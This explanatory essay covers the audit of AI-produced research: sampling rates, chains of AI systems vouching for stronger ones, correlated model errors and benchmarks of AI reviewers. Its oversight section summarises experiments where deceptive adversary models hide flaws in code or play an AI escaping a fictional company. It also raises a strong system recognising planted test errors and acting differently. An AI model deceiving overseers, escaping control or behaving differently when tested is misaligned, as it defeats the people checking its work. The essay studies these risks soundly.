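Game theorists have studied this problem since the early 1960s, when Melvin Dresher analysed inspections under arms-control agreements. A successful audit makes flaws rarer, which removes the auditor's reason to continue. If reading a result takes ten hours, catching a flaw saves 200 hours and the auditor catches 80% of flaws, reading saves time on average only when more than about 6% of results are flawed. An auditor who decides week by week will stop once the rate falls below that, and authors can then be careless again without being caught. Institutions therefore do better to fix the audit rate in advance and keep to it even when the auditors find nothing.

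Experiments suggest that audits deter people, within limits. In 2007 Benjamin Olken published a study of about 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. Raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% reduced the share of spending that went missing by about eight percentage points. Even when an audit was certain, roughly a fifth of the money still went missing.

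Who pays the auditor also matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the real ones were higher. In 2013 Esther Duflo and colleagues described a trial in which a central fund paid auditors, the researchers assigned them to factories at random, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. First Proof accepts unrestricted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose systems it tests. It doesn't use them to pay its editorial board, and it publishes the referees' reports so readers can check for lenient grading.

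An AI system has no salary or reputation to lose, so a penalty has to change the system's training or fall on the people who run it. First Proof applies such a penalty on a small scale by giving wrong proofs negative scores, down to −1, and unanswered problems zero. If a right proof scores 1 and a wrong one −1, submitting raises the expected score only when the system is more likely to be right than wrong. Siege declined five of the ten problems in the third batch and got three of the other five right. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that this scoring accounts for the burden of reading an incorrect proof. A journal could do something similar by returning a company's whole batch when the auditors confirm one serious flaw in the sample.

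### The other forty-nine

Suppose an auditor reads 20 of 1,000 results and approves the batch only if none of the 20 is flawed. The auditor would give the same answer about an unread result whether it was sound or flawed. For the 980 unread results, *s* equals *f*, so under the earlier test the sign-off on them is a rubber stamp.

The auditor's answer does depend on the quality of the batch. The auditor approves the batch 98% of the time if one of its 1,000 results is flawed, 67% of the time if 20 are, and about 1% of the time if 200 are. Reading one result in fifty is a good way to stop a very bad process, but it can't reliably separate a good process from a mediocre one. The auditor exercises meaningful judgement over the process only if the producer can't predict which results will be sampled, the auditor has time to read each one properly, and the auditor has the authority to hold back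 the entire batch.

An auditor who checks 20 of 1,000 results can honestly write "We sampled this batch and found no flaws in 20 results", but marking every result "reviewed" would be false for 980 of them. If an error in a particular result would be intolerable, as with a safety case for a powerful AI system, somebody should take that result out of the batch and examine it in full.

The judgement also stops applying when the process changes. Between June and October, OpenAI's entry in First Proof switched from GPT-5.5 Pro to GPT-6 Astra, and ProofCouncil moved to the newer models too. Each solved two more problems than before, and errors in the new proofs may be of a different kind. The ten reviewers in the earlier example need five weeks to read 150 results, enough to show that the error rate is probably below about 2%. If the company replaces its model every month, they will have to start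 again before they finish.

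## Can trust be passed along a chain of AI systems?

An audit of a sample goes out of date when a company replaces the model that produced the results. Reviewers wouldn't have to start again each time if the old, tested model could vouch for the new one. That is the idea behind a trusted distillation chain, a sequence of AI systems in which each checks or condenses the work of a stronger one until a person can judge what is left. In a simple version:

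1. People test system A on problems whose answers they know, until they trust it to judge a certain kind of work.
2. A stronger system, B, produces work of that kind and A checks it. If B's work keeps passing, people trust B as well.
3. B then checks a still stronger system, C.
4. When C writes a 1,000-page argument, B cuts it to 100 pages and A cuts that to ten, which a person reads.

This person has read 1% as many pages as C wrote and has tested only A. How far their approval can be trusted depends on what is lost from one system to the next.

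### Amplification and summaries of summaries

The idea grew out of iterated amplification, a training method proposed in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018). A person who can't answer a hard question alone splits it into easier ones, gives each to a copy of an AI model and combines the answers. To compare two designs for a transit system, the person might ask one copy about costs and another about which passengers each design would serve badly, then decide how much each answer matters. The person and the copies together do slightly better than one copy would alone, so the model learns to imitate the team's answers. The person then works with copies of the improved model, and the cycle repeats.

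Christiano and colleagues tried this on five small puzzles, with a program standing in for the person. In one, the model sees a fixed rule for shuffling 64 items and must work out where an item lands after up to 63 shuffles. The program asks where the item is after half the shuffles, then where that position leads after the other half. The models learned almost as quickly as models that trained on the right answers. The program supplied at most 24,000 examples of how to split a question, compared with tens of millions of answered questions for ordinary training. Accuracy fell a little with each extra level of splitting, because a hard answer needs several easier ones to be right. The researchers concede that the puzzles don't show whether people can split up real problems.

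In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI tried a related method with real people. They trained models to summarise short sections of a book, then to summarise the summaries until only one was left. People judged each summary against the text it summarised, so they could train the model without reading whole books, which would have cost more than 50 times as much per example. For the final test, two people read each of 40 new books. They gave over 5% of the best model's summaries six points out of seven, but on average the model did much worse than human writers. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the individual steps, because errors accumulated from every level.

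One of these errors came from a passage in *Pride and Prejudice* in which someone asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that he wants a dance, but the model was given only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Every later summary could be faithful to its input and still repeat the mistake. Wu and colleagues also worry about details that are too minor to be included in any one summary but matter together. In research, these might be slight oddities in 20 experiments that together show a measuring instrument is drifting.

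Wu and colleagues kept every intermediate summary, so a reader who doubts a sentence can trace it back to the original passage. Iterated amplification doesn't preserve the working in this way. The model learns from the team's answers, and Christiano and colleagues expect that it will generally reach them by a different procedure. Checking how the team reached its answers is therefore not enough to check the model. This kind of training is called distillation, and Wu and colleagues deliberately left it out. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the person, with the model's help, inspects the model whenever training changes it.

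A model that trains on another's answers doesn't simply copy its mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), larger models trained on answers from small models that had specialised in 15 language tasks. The small models averaged 79.2% accuracy, and the larger ones improved from 75.1% to 82.5%. The improvement is encouraging, but it also means that tests of the first model are a poor guide to how the second will behave.

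### Two sums

Suppose a chain has five links, each of which preserves a claim correctly 97% of the time, and the links fail independently. The claim survives the whole chain with probability

$$0.97^5 \approx 0.86$$

If the final summary should contain 20 claims, about three of them will be wrong or missing. To keep 97% of claims intact over five links, each link would need to be about 99.4% reliable.

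Adding checkers can make a link more reliable, but only if they don't all miss the same flaws. Suppose three systems check the same result and each misses one flaw in ten. If their misses are independent, all three miss only one flaw in 1,000. If they share a blind spot and miss the same flaws, together they still miss one in ten, the same as a single checker.

Checkers that share even some blind spots can let through far more flaws than independent ones. If each of three systems misses one flaw in ten, and half of those misses are flaws that none of the three can detect, about one flaw in 20 gets past them all, which is 50 times the rate for independent checkers. Extra checkers can also block sound work. If each wrongly rejects one sound result in ten, independently, and one rejection is enough to block a result, three checkers will block about 27% of sound results.

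### Oversight across a widening gap

In a chain, a weaker system may have to catch a stronger one that is trying to fool it. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play four games between an overseer and an adversary. In one, the adversary hid a flaw in a program and the overseer inspected the code. In another, the adversary played an AI trying to escape from a fictional company. The other two were a debate in front of a judge and Mafia, a party game in which villagers try to identify a secret killer. The researchers worked out how skill in each role rises with a model's general ability, measuring both on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to win about 10 of every 11 games.

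Engels and colleagues then calculated how often a chain would succeed if the strongest system were 400 points above the one that people trusted at the start. With the best number of links, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the hidden-flaw game and 9.4% in the escape game. A judge who guesses in a debate is right half the time, so even that result is poor. Success fell further as the gap grew. These are projections from curves fitted to tests of single links, and they never ran a whole chain. The models were deceptive only because their prompts told them to be, and people would often have found the hidden flaws obvious.

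It might seem that dividing a large gap into small steps would always help, but it can make things worse. Suppose skill at a game rises point for point with general ability and the total gap is 400 points. Using the formulas of Engels and colleagues, the chance that every step succeeds is:

| Steps | Game that is even between equally able players | Game that favours the overseer by 400 points |
|---|---|---|
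| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% |

In the even game, each extra step is another contest the overseer will probably lose. In the game that favours the overseer, two easy steps are better than one hard one, but four give the adversary too many chances. So a chain can help only when checking is already easier than deceiving. There is some reason for hope, because in three of the four games overseers gained more from general ability than adversaries did.

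If people keep extending the chain, oversight also has to succeed at every step. Engels and colleagues suggest measuring the chain's half-life. If each new model brings a 2% risk that oversight fails permanently, the chance that it hasn't failed drops to about half after 34 models, which is less than three years at one model a month.

### Whether models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares different models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On another leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built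 them. Some questions probably have one especially tempting wrong option, which would mislead people too.

Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure that accounts for how often accurate models would agree by chance. They also had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 others without an answer key, and each judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own. For example, one Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

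Kim and colleagues tested AI judges that marked other models' answers by comparing them with their own. The judges overrated weaker models because they accepted mistakes they shared, and underrated stronger models because they marked right answers wrong on questions they had got wrong themselves. At every link in a chain, a weaker system judges a stronger one, so judges like these would reject many of the correct answers that only the stronger system can produce.

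These experiments used older models and questions with short answers. A checker that follows an argument step by step can accept a conclusion it would never have reached itself. But *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes a way of using AI agents for economic theory, acknowledges that a flawed lemma would go undetected if both the proposing and verifying systems accepted it.

### How well AI reviewers catch errors

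The best way to test a link in the chain is to give it work with known errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best of eleven AI systems caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all eleven together caught 93. Running the same model three times, by contrast, found no additional errors. If the systems had missed errors independently, there would have been about a 1.5% chance that even one error would escape all of them, but seven did.

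All seven errors were omissions, where Litvak had deleted something the paper needed. One deletion was a statement that the authors had reported every measure and exclusion. Without that statement, a reader can't tell whether they reported only their favourable results. Omissions are the errors that a chain of AI systems is most likely to introduce when it condenses text.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints and found that the choice of model mattered most. With the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the errors in astrophysics papers and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9%. With longer instructions, the best systems caught about 71% in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. Tools helped where a model couldn't rely on its own knowledge. Claude caught 79% of the numerical errors in astrophysics by reading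 and 91% when it could also run code. The researchers' own system, which always fetches the cited papers, caught 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 27%.

Other tests give much lower figures. *ProReviewer* (2026) used 115 papers, each with one error in a finding, result or conclusion. The best system caught 27%, and three systems that relied on prompting caught between 15% and 21%. The best system had recorded some of the errors it missed in its working log, but dropped them when it condensed its work into the final review.

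Results for code vary just as widely. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the best review agent caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before merging a change and 64.2% of those that people found only afterwards. The later bugs may be harder to find, but the gap also suggests that AI reviewers tend to miss what human reviewers miss. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), which measures how often reviewers find one particular known defect, the strongest systems found it about a third of the time. In an earlier version, *CR-Bench* (2026), none of four agents caught a single memory defect, so for that kind of bug, approval from all four would have been no better than approval from one. The agents probably missed these defects because they usually show up only when the program runs.

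*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports that ordinary prompting repeatedly approved invalid arguments. A checker that examined each step separately rejected all ten invalid proofs and accepted eight of 11 valid ones. This gives an *s* of 73% and an *f* of zero, but with only ten invalid proofs, the true *f* could be as high as 26%. Some verifiers err mostly by being too lenient. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) examines 17 solutions on which its verifier and GPT-5.4 disagreed. The verifier was wrong on 13, and in ten of those it had accepted a solution that left out an important step.

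False alarms get less attention than missed errors. Zubeldia and colleagues put the false-positive rate below 10% for most systems, and mathematics was the main source of false positives. Litvak didn't measure the rate, but the system that caught 71 errors made 512 comments on ten papers, or about 51 per paper. If an expert needed ten minutes to deal with each comment, an average paper would take eight and a half hours, almost as long as the ten-hour review the comments were meant to replace.

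### Exact links and planted errors

Some links can pass a claim along without losing anything. A kernel can confirm that a shortened Lean proof still proves the same theorem, so shortening checked this way is exact for practical purposes, however many times it is repeated. If four of the five links in the earlier calculation were exact, the claim would survive 97% of the time instead of 86%. Rerunning code gives a similar guarantee for a calculation. But a chain that ends in an explanation people can read still has at least one inexact link, the step from formal proof to ordinary language.

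People can test the inexact links as a whole by inserting results with known flaws at the top of the chain and counting how many reach the bottom marked as sound. Running the same test with results known to be sound as well gives *s* and *f* for the entire chain. This method doesn't assume that the checkers are independent, because any shared blind spot shows up in the count. A strong claim requires many planted errors. If 100 go in and none gets through, the chain probably misses fewer than 3%. Showing that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 planted errors, with none getting through.

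AI can plant errors in such numbers. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) describes a program that inserts contradictions of a chosen type and severity into papers and can keep moving on to new ones. Since the errors are artificial, a system can't find them by searching the web. But planted errors may be unlike the mistakes that AI systems make when nobody is testing them. Litvak's first set was so easy that the models found nearly all the errors, and he concedes that nobody knows how common each kind of error is in real papers. He also couldn't fully verify his own test, because he spot-checked the errors without reading every paper closely.

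Real mistakes that experts have already found make a better test than planted ones. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses the referees' reports from First Proof's second batch, which cover 16 AI-written proofs containing 24 errors. A verifier gets credit only if it correctly locates an error and explains why it is wrong. This standard is high, but examples are few because they depend on the same scarce experts. Neither kind of test rules out a strong system that recognises planted errors and behaves differently when it sees them.

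### What the last person judges

The person at the end of the chain can judge either the finding itself or the record of how well the chain works. To judge the finding, they read the ten pages and decide whether the argument holds. Suppose a flaw has a 14% chance of no longer being visible after five links, and the reader is the careful reviewer from the earlier test, who approves 95% of sound results and 20% of those with a visible flaw. This reader approves about 31% of flawed results, so *s/f* falls from 4.75 to 3.1, which is still far better than the hurried reviewer's. But this requires a ten-page version that keeps the reasoning. For some results, the short version may only be able to state that several systems checked them, which leaves the reader no argument to judge.

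The person judging the record decides whether to rely on the chain for this kind of result. The record might show that the chain let through three of 1,000 planted errors in March, that it rejected 12% of sound results, and that one of its links has changed since. Someone who understands these figures and can stop using the chain is meaningfully judging the procedure, but not each finding, because they sign whatever the chain passes. An honest label would give the chain's error rates and say that no person has assessed the result.

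Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven might still count this as human control, because their tracking condition applies to whole systems of people and machines. They would also want somebody to answer for the decision to adopt the chain. Even then, people could keep control of the chain without anyone being able to explain why a result is true.

In iterated amplification, human judgement is part of the chain, because a person's choices about how to split a question and weigh the answers define what counts as a good answer. But Christiano and colleagues also trained a model to predict those choices, so the person had to make far fewer of them. They expect that a sufficiently capable model could take over even the choice of subquestions. The person's judgement would then affect the chain only through the model's training.

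Existing chains still rely on experts. For *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2026), Google put its model's output through a long series of automated checks, and human experts then verified the work. In one case the model reviewed a preprint that claimed a breakthrough in cryptography and found a fatal flaw that earlier human reviewers had missed. The preprint's definition required a property to hold perfectly, but its construction achieved it only statistically. An expert can confirm that mismatch by comparing two passages, but still has to read the proof when a chain finds no flaw.

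Monperrus would remove the expert because he thinks the checker should "live in the same technological space as the producer". But somebody would still have to decide how many missed errors are tolerable, and the answer is very different for a mathematical conjecture than for a drug dose. A person can decide this once for all the results a chain handles, but has to decide again, with new tests, whenever anyone replaces a system in the chain.
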